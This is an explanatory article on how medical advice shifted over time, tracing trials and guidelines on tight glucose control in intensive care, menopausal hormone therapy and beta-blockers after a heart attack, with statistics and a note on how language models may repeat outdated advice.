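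The Leuven team then tested tight control in its medical unit and published the result in 2006. *Delving into the complexities of the interplay between acute kidney injury* reports that 37.3% of patients died under tight control and 40.0% under conventional treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

American guidelines still recommended tight control after the second Leuven trial had failed to confirm the first. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) cites two examples, the clinical endocrinologists' guideline of 2007 and the American Diabetes Association's standards for 2008. A 2008 meta-analysis also found no significant effect on deaths. Some doctors rarely used tight control because it took a lot of work, it could push blood sugar dangerously low, and nobody knew whether other hospitals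 could repeat Leuven's results.

### NICE-SUGAR

Finfer and Chittock reported NICE-SUGAR, the trial that changed the advice. Between 2004 and 2008, 42 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, enrolled 6,104 adults whose doctors expected them to need at least three days of intensive care. The investigators had planned for 4,000 patients but raised the number after the 2006 Leuven result so they could detect a smaller difference in deaths.

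The tight-control group had a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL. In the conventional group, staff gave insulin only when blood sugar exceeded 180, and reduced and then stopped it when the level fell below 144. Blood sugar averaged 115 mg/dL under tight control, slightly above the target, and 144 under conventional control.

Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5%) in the tight-control group had died, against 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) in the conventional group. The number of patients treated per extra death is 1 divided by the difference in risk:

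1 / (0.275 − 0.249) = 1 / 0.026 ≈ 38

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points, so the true figure could be between one extra death in 250 patients and one in 21. This harm is much less certain than the harm in CAST. But tight control would have needed a clear benefit to justify its risks and workload, and this result makes an average benefit very unlikely.

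Severe low blood sugar, at or below 40 mg/dL, occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional group, or about one extra case for every 16 patients under tight control. Low blood sugar this severe is dangerous because the brain depends on glucose, and a sedated patient cannot report feeling unwell.

As in CAST, doctors at the bedside could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. The two groups spent about the same time in intensive care, in hospital and on ventilators, and developed new organ failure at similar rates. Death rates at 28 days did not differ significantly either (22.3% against 20.8%).

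Finfer and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. Heart and circulation problems killed 345 patients under tight control and 269 under conventional control, which accounts for nearly the whole difference. Low blood sugar is an obvious possible cause, but severe episodes alone probably cannot explain the result. The tight-control group had 191 more patients with severe episodes and 78 more deaths, so the episodes would have had to kill about two in five of those additional patients. A later analysis of the trial, *Hypoglycemia and risk of death in critically ill patients*, linked moderate episodes to death as well, with a higher risk after repeated ones. However, the link was especially strong in patients whose blood sugar had dropped severely without insulin treatment, and their low blood sugar may have been a sign that they were already dying.

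### Why the trials disagree

The table compares the two Leuven trials, NICE-SUGAR and the more recent TGC-fast. Death rates are comparable only within a row, since the trials enrolled different patients and counted deaths over different periods.

| Trial | Patients | Tight target (mg/dL) | Comparison target (mg/dL) | Deaths, tight | Deaths, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, surgical (2001) | 1,548 | 80–110 | 180–200 | 4.6% in intensive care | 8.0% |
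| Leuven, medical (2006) | 1,200 | 80–110 | 180–200 | 37.3% in hospital | 40.0% |
| NICE-SUGAR (2009) | 6,104 | 81–108 | 180 or less | 27.5% within 90 days | 24.9% |
| TGC-fast (2023) | 9,230 | 80–110 | 180–215 | 10.5% within 90 days | 10.1% |

One possibility is that the first result was partly luck. It rested on about 100 deaths, while NICE-SUGAR recorded 1,580. The first trial also stopped early, and trials that stop early because the benefit looks large tend to overstate it, since results fluctuate as patients come in and the team is likely to stop at a high point. NICE-SUGAR had only two planned interim checks and a much stricter rule for stopping, which required a difference of about three standard errors.

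The first Leuven trial also took place in a single unit, whose staff may have been unusually good at adjusting insulin. The type of patient does not explain the disagreement. That trial tested surgical patients, while most of those in NICE-SUGAR were medical, but surgical patients in NICE-SUGAR also died more often under tight control (24.5%) than under conventional control (19.8%).

Feeding is a more promising explanation. According to *Type 2 diabetes mellitus and sepsis*, the Leuven benefit depended partly on heart surgery patients who had received intravenous glucose. Patients in NICE-SUGAR got about 70% of their calories through a feeding tube. Intravenous glucose raises blood sugar more, so insulin may have protected the Leuven patients from high blood sugar that their feeding had made worse. The Leuven team also aimed to keep its conventional group at 180 to 200 mg/dL, while the conventional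 group in NICE-SUGAR averaged 144. Both trials could therefore be right if very high blood sugar is harmful and so is forcing it down to normal.

Critics of NICE-SUGAR also point to measurement error. Hospitals in the trial used whatever devices they had, including bedside meters, which can be inaccurate in very sick patients. If a meter reads 20% too high and shows 81 mg/dL, the bottom of the tight range, the true level is under 68, which is already low. The same error at a reading of 160 does no harm, because the true level is 133. Imprecise meters therefore make a low target more dangerous than a high one. This criticism is fair if NICE-SUGAR is treated as a test of the biology, but weaker if it is treated as a guide to practice, because most hospitals used ordinary meters too.

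TGC-fast addressed both feeding and measurement. Its protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, describes withholding early intravenous feeding, as had become standard. Staff measured blood sugar in arterial blood with accurate analysers and used software to guide insulin doses in the tight-control group. Severe low blood sugar was rare, at 1.0% under tight control and 0.7% under liberal control, and deaths within 90 days were about equal.

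Tight control seems fairly safe with good equipment, but it does not save lives in patients fed the modern way. *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction* suggests that these patients had less to gain because their blood sugar was not very high to begin with. TGC-fast cannot show whether the original Leuven benefit was real, because its patients were fed differently from the Leuven patients.

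### The advice since 2009

When NICE-SUGAR came out, Chittock said that professional organisations would have to adjust their recommendations (Medical Xpress, *New study set to change how critically ill patients are treated*, 2009), and they did. Bashura (2016), in *Hospital Management of Diabetes*, summarises the American Diabetes Association's 2015 advice as a target of 140 to 180 mg/dL and adds that a target below 110 "is no longer recommended". In 2016 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which issues international guidelines on life-threatening infection, recommended an upper limit of 180 rather than 110, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. Readers can tell from such wording that the earlier advice has lapsed, which they could not tell from the American heart guidelines that dropped old advice without comment.

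The advice in 2026 is much the same. NEJM Clinician reports that the American Diabetes Association tells doctors to start or step up treatment when blood sugar reaches 180 mg/dL at least twice within 24 hours. The German-language guideline *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* (2026) sets a target of 140 to 180 mg/dL for most critically ill patients. It allows a lower target of 110 to 140, still above the Leuven range, for selected patients if doctors can achieve this without significant low blood sugar.

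*HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* discusses the open question of whether people with diabetes, whose bodies are used to higher blood sugar, should have higher targets. *Beyond blood glucose targets* reports that targets still vary in French intensive care units, and that tighter targets are associated with more episodes of severe low blood sugar.

The old conclusion is still easy to find. The abstract of the 2001 paper concludes that keeping blood sugar at or below 110 reduces deaths in surgical intensive care. Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Surgical Trial* says that tight control improves survival in surgical patients, while the site's page on NICE-SUGAR reports more deaths. Both pages summarise their own trial fairly, but someone who finds only the first could get the wrong advice. *Intensive Insulin Therapy*, an appraisal of the Leuven trial on another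 website, The Bottom Line, avoids this by telling readers near the top to read it together with NICE-SUGAR. The conflict between the trials is a natural test for language models, and the DriftMedQA paper uses NICE-SUGAR as its example of changed advice.

### What intensive care units did

Changing a guideline does not necessarily change how patients are treated. In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2015), Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues examined 353,464 admissions to 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. They counted a patient's blood sugar as tightly controlled if the most extreme reading on the first day was between 80 and 110 mg/dL. They then looked for changes in the trend after each trial.

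Before the Leuven paper, 17.2% of admissions met this definition. Afterwards the share grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter, and if that pace held, it reached about 26 to 28% by the time of NICE-SUGAR. Adoption was slow, and most patients never had tight control by this measure. But the share did not fall in the nearly four years of data after NICE-SUGAR.

The share of patients with low blood sugar (below 70 mg/dL) had been rising since the Leuven paper, but it fell by a relative 22% right after NICE-SUGAR and then stayed level. Perhaps doctors took more care to avoid low blood sugar while keeping the tight target.

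The measure is crude. Some patients have a reading between 80 and 110 without any insulin, which is probably why 17.2% already counted as tightly controlled before the Leuven paper was published. First-day readings also show little of what doctors did later in the stay. Still, the measure detected the slow adoption after 2001, so it should have detected a retreat of similar size after 2009. A 2015 summary from the American College of Physicians is titled *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it*.

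### Why practices outlive the evidence

Tight control may be an unusually persistent practice. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on how medicine abandons practices, found 39 studies that measured a practice's use after evidence turned against it. Use fell in 36 of them. The review counted any reduction, however small, and did not compare the speed of abandonment with the speed of adoption, so these results do not show that doctors usually stop promptly.

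Use fell in all 13 studies where somebody had taken active steps, such as retraining staff or withdrawing a drug from the market, and in 23 of the 26 where nobody had. The review concludes that active steps work best, which is plausible, but these numbers are weak support for it. If the three studies in which use did not fall had been scattered at random among the 39, all three would have been in the group without active steps 28% of the time.

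Doctors kept prescribing the slimming drugs fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine after reports of harm, until the drugs left the market. Prescriptions for cisapride, a stomach drug, did not fall after the Food and Drug Administration added its strongest warning to the label. In England, reminders about official "do not do" recommendations on caesarean sections and fertility procedures had no measurable effect.

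According to the review, habit is one obstacle, along with historical, political, social and economic ones, and doctors may slip back into an old practice without noticing. Regulators also cannot end tight control by taking insulin off the market, because patients still need it. Units have to change the target in their own protocols and retrain the staff who adjust the doses.

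## Hormone therapy at menopause

The advice on hormones at menopause has changed direction more often than the advice on tight blood sugar control, which did so once. At menopause the ovaries make much less oestrogen and progesterone, and many women get hot flushes, night sweats and vaginal dryness. Hormone therapy replaces some of these hormones. Women with a uterus take oestrogen together with a progestogen (progesterone or a similar drug), because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the uterine lining. Women who have had a hysterectomy can take oestrogen alone.

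Doctors have prescribed hormones at menopause both to relieve symptoms and to protect healthy women from heart disease and other illnesses of later life. A large trial discredited the preventive use in 2002, and many women and doctors then stopped using hormones for symptoms as well. Medical bodies have since returned to recommending hormones to treat symptoms, but not to prevent disease.

### The case for prevention

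Heart disease is uncommon in women before menopause and common afterwards, so doctors suspected that oestrogen protects the heart. Observational studies, mostly of oestrogen alone, seemed to confirm this, as women who took hormones had 30 to 50% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths than women who did not. Oestrogen also improved cholesterol levels, which made the theory more plausible. Long-term users had 8 to 30% more breast cancer, but heart disease kills far more women than breast cancer does, so the benefit seemed to outweigh the risk.

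In a 1992 guideline on preventive hormone therapy, the American College of Physicians advised all women past menopause to consider hormones. It judged that women with coronary heart disease, or at increased risk of it, were likely to benefit, but that the best course for women at average risk was unclear. The review behind the guideline included a warning that nobody had adequately studied how the added progestogen affected the heart.

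### HERS

The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), published in 1998, tested hormones in the women who, according to the guideline, were most likely to benefit. Investigators randomly assigned 2,763 women with coronary disease, aged 67 on average, to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestogen or to a placebo. Over about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease.

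The hormones lowered "bad" cholesterol by 11% and raised "good" cholesterol by 10% compared with placebo, but did not prevent heart attacks. Cholesterol was a surrogate outcome, as extra heartbeats were in CAST. The hormones also nearly tripled the risk of blood clots in the veins and lungs, which occurred in 34 women on hormones and 12 on placebo.

Coronary events were about 50% more common among women taking hormones in the first year, but less common in the fourth and fifth. The investigators therefore advised against starting hormones to protect the heart, but thought that women already taking them could reasonably continue. A longer follow-up, published in 2002, found no late benefit.

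### The Women's Health Initiative

HERS left open whether hormones could prevent heart disease in women who did not yet have it. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a research programme funded by the US government, ran two randomised trials on this question in women aged 50 to 79. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reported on the trial in which 16,608 women with a uterus took combined hormones or a placebo. According to NEJM Clinician, the National Institutes of Health stopped this trial after 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5 because breast cancer had exceeded the safety threshold.

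The second trial gave oestrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. It also ended early, after 6.8 years, because oestrogen raised the risk of stroke and did not protect the heart. *Effects of conjugated equine estrogen in postmenopausal women with hysterectomy* (2004) gives the results.

The table shows the results of both trials. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in two groups, so 1.26 means the rate was 26% higher among women taking hormones. The other columns give the extra (+) or avoided (−) events per 10,000 women treated for a year.

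| Outcome | Combined: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Per 10,000 a year | Oestrogen alone: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Per 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | +7 | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12) | −5 |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | +8 | 1.39 (1.10 to 1.77) | +12 |
| Clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) | +8 | 1.34 (0.87 to 2.06) | +3 |
| Breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | +8 | 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) | −7 |
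| Bowel cancer | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) | −6 | 1.08 (0.75 to 1.55) | +1 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | −5 | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.91) | −6 |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.18) | −1 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | +3 |

The two regimens differ most on breast cancer, which became more common with combined hormones and, if anything, less common with oestrogen alone. The claim that "hormones cause breast cancer" is therefore too broad, but women with a uterus cannot simply drop the progestogen. Neither regimen noticeably changed the overall death rate.

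### 26 per cent or eight in 10,000

In 2002, newspapers reported that hormones raised the risk of breast cancer by 26%, heart disease by 29% and stroke by 41%. These figures are correct, but they do not show how common the diseases were to begin with. About 30 in 10,000 women on placebo developed breast cancer each year, compared with 38 in 10,000 on combined hormones. This increase is probably much smaller than many women imagined when they heard "26%".

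People who see only the small absolute number can underestimate the harm. About six million American women were taking combined hormones in 2002, so eight extra breast cancers per 10,000 women a year would come to 4,800 extra cases annually. The real number was probably lower, since many users were younger than the women in the trial. The risk also accumulates. Rossouw and colleagues combined the main harms and benefits into one index, counting each woman's first serious event, and found 19 more events per 10,000 women a year among those taking hormones. Over the 5.2 years of the trial, that is about one additional woman in 100 having such an event.

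Whether a risk of one in 100 is acceptable depends on why a woman takes the pill. A healthy woman who takes it to avoid disease is worse off, because it makes her more likely to get a serious disease. A woman whose hot flushes wake her several times a night may think the relief is worth that risk. Rossouw and colleagues addressed only the first case, concluding that women should not start or continue this regimen to prevent coronary disease.

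Many people took it to apply to hormones in general. In December 2002, Huffman wrote in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for American family doctors, that the risks of combined therapy seemed to outweigh its benefits and that physicians would need other ways to treat menopausal symptoms. By 2017, American women's use of hormones that act on the whole body had fallen by about 80% (OBG Management, 2017).

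### Why the observational studies misled

Women who took hormones in the 1980s tended to be richer, better educated and slimmer than those who did not, and they saw doctors more often, all of which lowers the risk of heart disease. The same problem, the "healthy adopter" effect, hid part of the danger of front sleeping. Researchers adjusted for such differences, but studies that took account of social class as well as the usual risk factors found little or no protection from hormones. Petitti and colleagues had also found a hint of the problem in 1987. Oestrogen users in their study died less often from accidents, suicide and murder, which hormones are unlikely to prevent.

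Timing caused a second error. In the Nurses' Health Study, the best known of these studies, American nurses filled in a questionnaire every two years. If a nurse started hormones and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire, the researchers could count her as a non-user. Women who stopped taking hormones after early problems also dropped out of the group of current users. The comparison therefore missed many events from the first year or two, when HERS found the most harm.

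In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, following each woman from when she started hormones. In the original analysis, current users appeared to have a little over half the coronary risk of women who had never used hormones. Most of this apparent protection came from the original method. In the reanalysis the hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole period and 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years.

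The observational studies' estimates for breast cancer and hip fracture roughly agreed with those from the combined-therapy trial. The studies were wrong mainly about heart disease, where differences between hormone users and non-users affected the results most.

### Does it help to start earlier?

Most of the nurses had begun taking hormones around menopause, while the average woman in the WHI was 63. This difference led to the timing hypothesis, which holds that oestrogen slows the build-up of fatty deposits in healthy arteries but can make existing deposits more likely to rupture. On this view, hormones help the heart if a woman starts early and harm it if she starts late.

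In 2007 the WHI investigators pooled both trials and sorted the women by time since menopause:

| Years since menopause at the start | Hazard ratio for coronary disease (95% interval) | Per 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) | −6 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) | +4 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) | +17 |

Women in their fifties also had a lower death rate on hormones, with a hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.51 to 0.96). In a 2004 meta-analysis of 30 trials, Salpeter and colleagues found that the odds of death were 39% lower on hormones in trials where the participants' average age was under 60. In a Danish trial of 1,006 women who had just reached menopause, 16 women on hormones died or had a heart attack or heart failure over ten years, compared with 33 women not taking them.

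This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The trend in the table had a p value of 0.02, but the investigators had set a stricter limit of 0.01 because they were making many comparisons. The confidence interval for the first row is consistent with no effect. The Danish trial had only 49 events and no placebo, and it was designed to study bones.

Pooling the regimens also hides a difference between them. Hsia, Langer and colleagues (2006), in *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease*, found a hazard ratio of 0.63 (0.36 to 1.08) for women in their fifties on oestrogen alone. For women of the same age on combined hormones, the WHI investigators reported 1.34 (0.82 to 2.19) in a 2013 analysis. The apparent benefit may be confined to women without a uterus, or both results may be due to chance.

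A trial to settle the matter would have to be very large, because few women in their fifties have heart attacks. Suppose hormones cut coronary disease by a quarter, from 20 to 15 cases per 10,000 women a year. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 380 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this, which means following about 43,000 women for five years. The two WHI trials together had fewer than 9,000 women in their fifties. Researchers have instead run smaller trials that measured the thickness of the neck arteries, which is again a surrogate outcome. One found slower thickening in women who started hormones within six years of menopause, and another found no effect.

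There is better evidence that hormones harm younger women less than that hormones protect them. Younger women have low baseline risks of stroke, clots and heart disease, so even the same hazard ratio as in older women produces few extra cases. A 2025 reanalysis of the WHI looked only at women who had hot flushes, which answers the complaint that the trials mostly enrolled women without symptoms. It found no clear effect on heart disease and stroke in women in their fifties, but two to three times the risk in those over 70. Breast cancer does not follow this pattern, since the relative increase with combined hormones was, if anything, larger in women who started soon after menopause.

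### The boxed warnings

In 2003 the FDA began adding the WHI findings to the labels of all oestrogen products for menopause. The labels came to include a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and dementia. The dementia warning was based on related WHI trials in women aged 65 and over, in which combined hormones led to 23 more cases per 10,000 women a year.

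The WHI tested one type of oestrogen pill, with or without one progestogen, but the warning also covered skin patches and low-dose vaginal creams. In *A Contemporary View of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, Levy and Simon (2025) object to applying the results to every product and every woman. The objection is strongest for the vaginal creams, because little oestrogen from them reaches the blood. Guideline committees had extended the CAST results on flecainide in much the same way.

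On 10 November 2025 the FDA (2025) asked manufacturers to change the labels as follows:

| Subject | Requested change |
|---|---|
| Heart disease and breast cancer | Removed from the box, but kept among the other warnings for whole-body products |
| Dementia | Removed from the whole label |
| Cancer of the uterine lining | Kept in the box for whole-body oestrogen taken alone, removed from the box elsewhere |
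| "Lowest effective dose for the shortest time" | Removed from the box |
| When to start | New advice to consider whole-body hormones for moderate to severe hot flushes before 60 or within ten years of menopause |

The agency's main reason was that women typically seek treatment at 45 to 55, well below the average age in the WHI. It also argued that the warning was keeping hormones from women who would benefit. About 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 in 2020. Roughly a third of women that age, or some 14 million, have moderate to severe hot flushes, but only about 2 million received a prescription. The gap probably includes women who are under-treated, but also women who cannot take hormones or do not want them.

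The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, went much further in its press release, claiming that women who start early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by up to 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. The trials do not establish either figure. HHS also said the new label recommends starting within ten years of menopause, but left out that the FDA's wording concerns women with moderate to severe hot flushes. A reader could easily take the release as a return to the advice of 1992.

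HHS also called the breast cancer finding statistically non-significant. This is defensible for the 2002 report, because the confidence interval includes no effect after adjustment for the trial's repeated checks of the data. But longer follow-up of the same women confirmed the increase in breast cancer with combined hormones. HHS added that the WHI formulation was no longer in common use. The same release announced a generic version of Premarin, the oestrogen that the WHI tested, and described Premarin as widely used.

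### Replies, and new labels

The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) welcomed the change. Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that other doctors objected to how the agency had made it. The FDA had consulted a panel of experts in July 2025 and invited public comments, but had not convened one of its formal advisory committees. According to Consultant360, the American Society of Clinical Oncology replied that whole-body hormones remain unsuitable for people who have had breast cancer, because the cancer could return. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, expected younger women to use hormone therapy more and said long-term safety data on the products they commonly take would be welcome.

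The FDA has approved the new labels in batches, for six products in February 2026 and for three patches on 30 October. According to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), that brought the total to nine, and the agency was still reviewing other proposals from the 29 companies that had submitted them. Officials said evidence for the latest revisions could follow later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that broad changes could make the risks less visible to patients with a history of hormone-sensitive cancer. For now, two similar products can carry different warnings only because the FDA has acted on one company's application and not the other's.

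### Treatment and prevention in 2026

Medical bodies largely agree on treating symptoms. In October 2026 ACOG updated its guidance for the first time since 2014. NPR's *Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia* (2026) reports that Robert Kauffman, who helped write the update, said at a press briefing that hormones are probably the best option for women with symptoms who are under 60 or within ten years of their last period. Women who have had a stroke, heart attack, blood clot or certain cancers should avoid hormones. Catherine Cansino, who also helped write the update, warned that exaggerated claims about hormones lead some people to take risks they shouldn't. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard professor who helped lead the WHI, said in ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026) that hormones should be the first treatment for bothersome symptoms, though they do not suit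 every woman.

The advice on prevention has changed little since the WHI. In November 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that HHS convenes, issued its latest recommendations against using combined hormones to prevent chronic conditions after menopause, and against using oestrogen alone for this purpose in women who have had a hysterectomy. Both recommendations have grade D, which the panel uses when a measure has no net benefit or does more harm than good. They do not apply to women seeking relief from symptoms. Harvard Health's *National task force updates recommendations on hormone therapy after menopause* makes the same distinction.

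Bone is a partial exception. Both WHI trials found fewer hip fractures among women taking hormones, and the FDA has approved some hormone products to prevent osteoporosis. The task force weighed this benefit against the harms and still advised against hormones for prevention in general.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a woman asks, "I'm 53, my periods stopped two years ago and I have terrible hot flushes. My father had a heart attack at 50. Should I take hormones?" She still has her uterus and has no medical reason to avoid hormones. She wants treatment for her hot flushes and is also worried about preventing heart disease.

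| Source | For her hot flushes | To protect her heart |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Physicians guideline, 1992 | Outside its scope, but doctors already used hormones for this | Probably yes, for many years, since her risk is raised |
| Product label, 2003 | Possible, at the lowest dose for the shortest time, with a prominent warning | No |
| ACOG guidance, 2026, and the task force's 2022 recommendation | Yes, probably the best option | No |

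A doctor following the 1992 guideline and one following the 2026 guidance might both prescribe hormones to a 53-year-old woman with hot flushes, but for different reasons. The first would expect her to take the pills for decades to protect her heart. The second would prescribe them for her hot flushes and review the treatment as she got older. If she had no hot flushes, she would be advised to take hormones in 1992, but not in 2003 or 2026. If she were 68, a doctor today would be much more cautious about prescribing them for hot flushes. A language model that has learned only that "the warning was lifted" could get either of these last two cases wrong.

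## Beta-blockers after a heart attack when the heart still pumps normally

The guidelines in the earlier cases now largely match the evidence, but those on beta-blockers are still catching up. For about forty years doctors have prescribed these drugs to nearly everyone who survives a heart attack. Trials published since 2024 suggest that patients whose hearts still pump normally gain little or nothing from long-term treatment, while patients with slightly weakened hearts probably do benefit. As of late 2026, the main American guideline still recommends that both groups start a beta-blocker.

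### The old trials

Beta-blockers occupy the receptors through which adrenaline stimulates the heart. The heart then beats more slowly and less forcefully, blood pressure falls, and the heart muscle needs less oxygen. The drugs also make dangerous heart rhythms less likely. Side effects include tiredness, dizziness, low blood pressure and a heartbeat that is too slow.

The case for beta-blockers after a heart attack rested on large randomised trials that measured survival. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reviews these trials. In one, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. In another, 14.4% of patients on timolol had a further heart attack, compared with 20.1% on placebo. In a meta-analysis from the late 1990s, long-term treatment reduced deaths by 23%, and guidelines came to recommend beta-blockers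 for life.

Most of these trials took place before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery. Today they usually do so within hours, by passing a thin tube into the artery and widening it with a balloon. Patients also get statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs. Less heart muscle dies, which leaves less scar tissue to set off dangerous rhythms. In the recent trials, only 3.6% of patients with normal pumping and no beta-blocker died over a median of 3.6 years.

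The old trials may therefore have been right about their own patients. CAST overturned a theory that nobody had properly tested, whereas trials had supported the use of beta-blockers before the patient population changed.

### Ejection fraction

The main measure of how well the heart pumps is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that leaves with each beat:

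ejection fraction = (volume before the beat − volume after it) / volume before the beat

If the chamber holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after the beat, the ejection fraction is 70/120, or 58%. Even a healthy heart never empties completely. In the recent trials, 50% or more counts as normal ("preserved"), 40 to 49% as mildly reduced, and less than 40% as reduced.

The dispute over beta-blockers after a heart attack concerns patients with an ejection fraction above 40%. The benefit is widely accepted for patients at or below that level. In a 2001 trial of 1,959 such patients, those given carvedilol had fewer deaths and fewer repeat heart attacks.

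### Trials of starting the drug

REDUCE-AMI, published in 2024, was the first large modern trial. It ran at 45 centres in Sweden, Estonia and New Zealand and enrolled only patients with a normal ejection fraction. About 95% of them had had an artery reopened. According to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction*, 199 of 2,508 patients in the beta-blocker group (7.9%) died or had another heart attack, compared with 208 of 2,512 in the other group (8.3%). The investigators designed the trial to detect a 25% reduction, as *Beta-blockers Fail to Improve Cardiovascular Outcomes* notes, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

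Two more trials reported in August 2025, and both included patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction. REBOOT, in Spain and Italy, found no benefit from beta-blockers, but BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which combined a Norwegian and a Danish trial after both had recruited too slowly, did. ACC's *To β or Not to β* (2026) gives that trial's counts as 394 events among 2,783 patients on beta-blockers (14.2%) and 454 among 2,791 without them (16.3%).

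The investigators then pooled individual patient records and divided the patients by ejection fraction. *Beta-blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) combined five trials: REDUCE-AMI, REBOOT, BETAMI, DANBLOCK and a small Japanese trial, CAPITAL-RCT. *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) combined the four that had enrolled such patients. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 favours taking the drug.

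| Trial or pooled analysis | Patients | Ejection fraction | Events counted | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) |
| REBOOT (2025) | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack, hospital admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned artery procedure, dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |
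| Pooled, normal | 17,801 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
| Pooled, mildly reduced | 1,885 | 40 to 49% | Death, heart attack, heart failure | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97) |

Among patients with a normal ejection fraction, 717 of 8,831 on beta-blockers (8.1%) had one of the three events, compared with 748 of 8,970 not on them (8.3%). The confidence interval includes both a small benefit and a small harm, from about three events prevented per 1,000 patients a year to about two caused.

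Patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction have more to gain, partly because they have more events without treatment. For them, a hazard ratio of 0.75 means roughly 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients a year, though the confidence interval is wide, from about one to 18.

The evidence that beta-blockers work differently in the two groups is weaker than it looks in the table. If they worked equally well in both, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large between the hazard ratios about 7% of the time. But beta-blockers are proven to help patients with an ejection fraction below 40%, so it is plausible that the benefit shrinks as pumping improves.

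### Why REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK seemed to disagree

The usual explanation for the different results of REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK is that the trials counted different events. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* contrasts the three kinds of event in REBOOT with the six in BETAMI-DANBLOCK. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* adds that high blood pressure and diabetes were less common among BETAMI-DANBLOCK patients. Another possible explanation is ejection fraction, since the benefit in BETAMI-DANBLOCK was larger in patients whose ejection fraction was below 50%.

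We can check these explanations against the pooled analysis, because Kristensen and colleagues counted the same three kinds of event in every trial and left out patients with an ejection fraction below 50%. The hazard ratio was then 1.09 (0.92 to 1.29) in REBOOT, 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) in BETAMI and 0.92 (0.70 to 1.20) in DANBLOCK. Combining the last two, with the same weighting as in the studies of sleeping position, gives about 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02). The original BETAMI-DANBLOCK report had the same estimate, so neither the choice of events nor the ejection fraction explains much of the gap.

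Dose doesn't explain the difference between the trials' results either. Cosentino and colleagues point out that many BETAMI-DANBLOCK patients took only 50 mg of metoprolol a day, while REDUCE-AMI required at least 100 mg. If dose mattered, we would expect the trial with the lower dose to show less benefit.

Much of the disagreement may be chance. The two original confidence intervals overlap, and a hazard ratio of 0.95 is consistent with both trials. The results look more opposed than they are because only one was statistically significant. People also single out these two trials because they disagree. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that only about 20% of the variation in results across all five trials was beyond what chance would produce.

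### Stopping the drug

Millions of people already take a beta-blocker because of a past heart attack. The trials above enrolled patients within two weeks of a heart attack, so they do not show whether long-term users can safely stop. Someone who has taken the drug for years has tolerated it and survived the most dangerous period. Their body has also adapted to it, so their heart rate and blood pressure can rebound when they stop.

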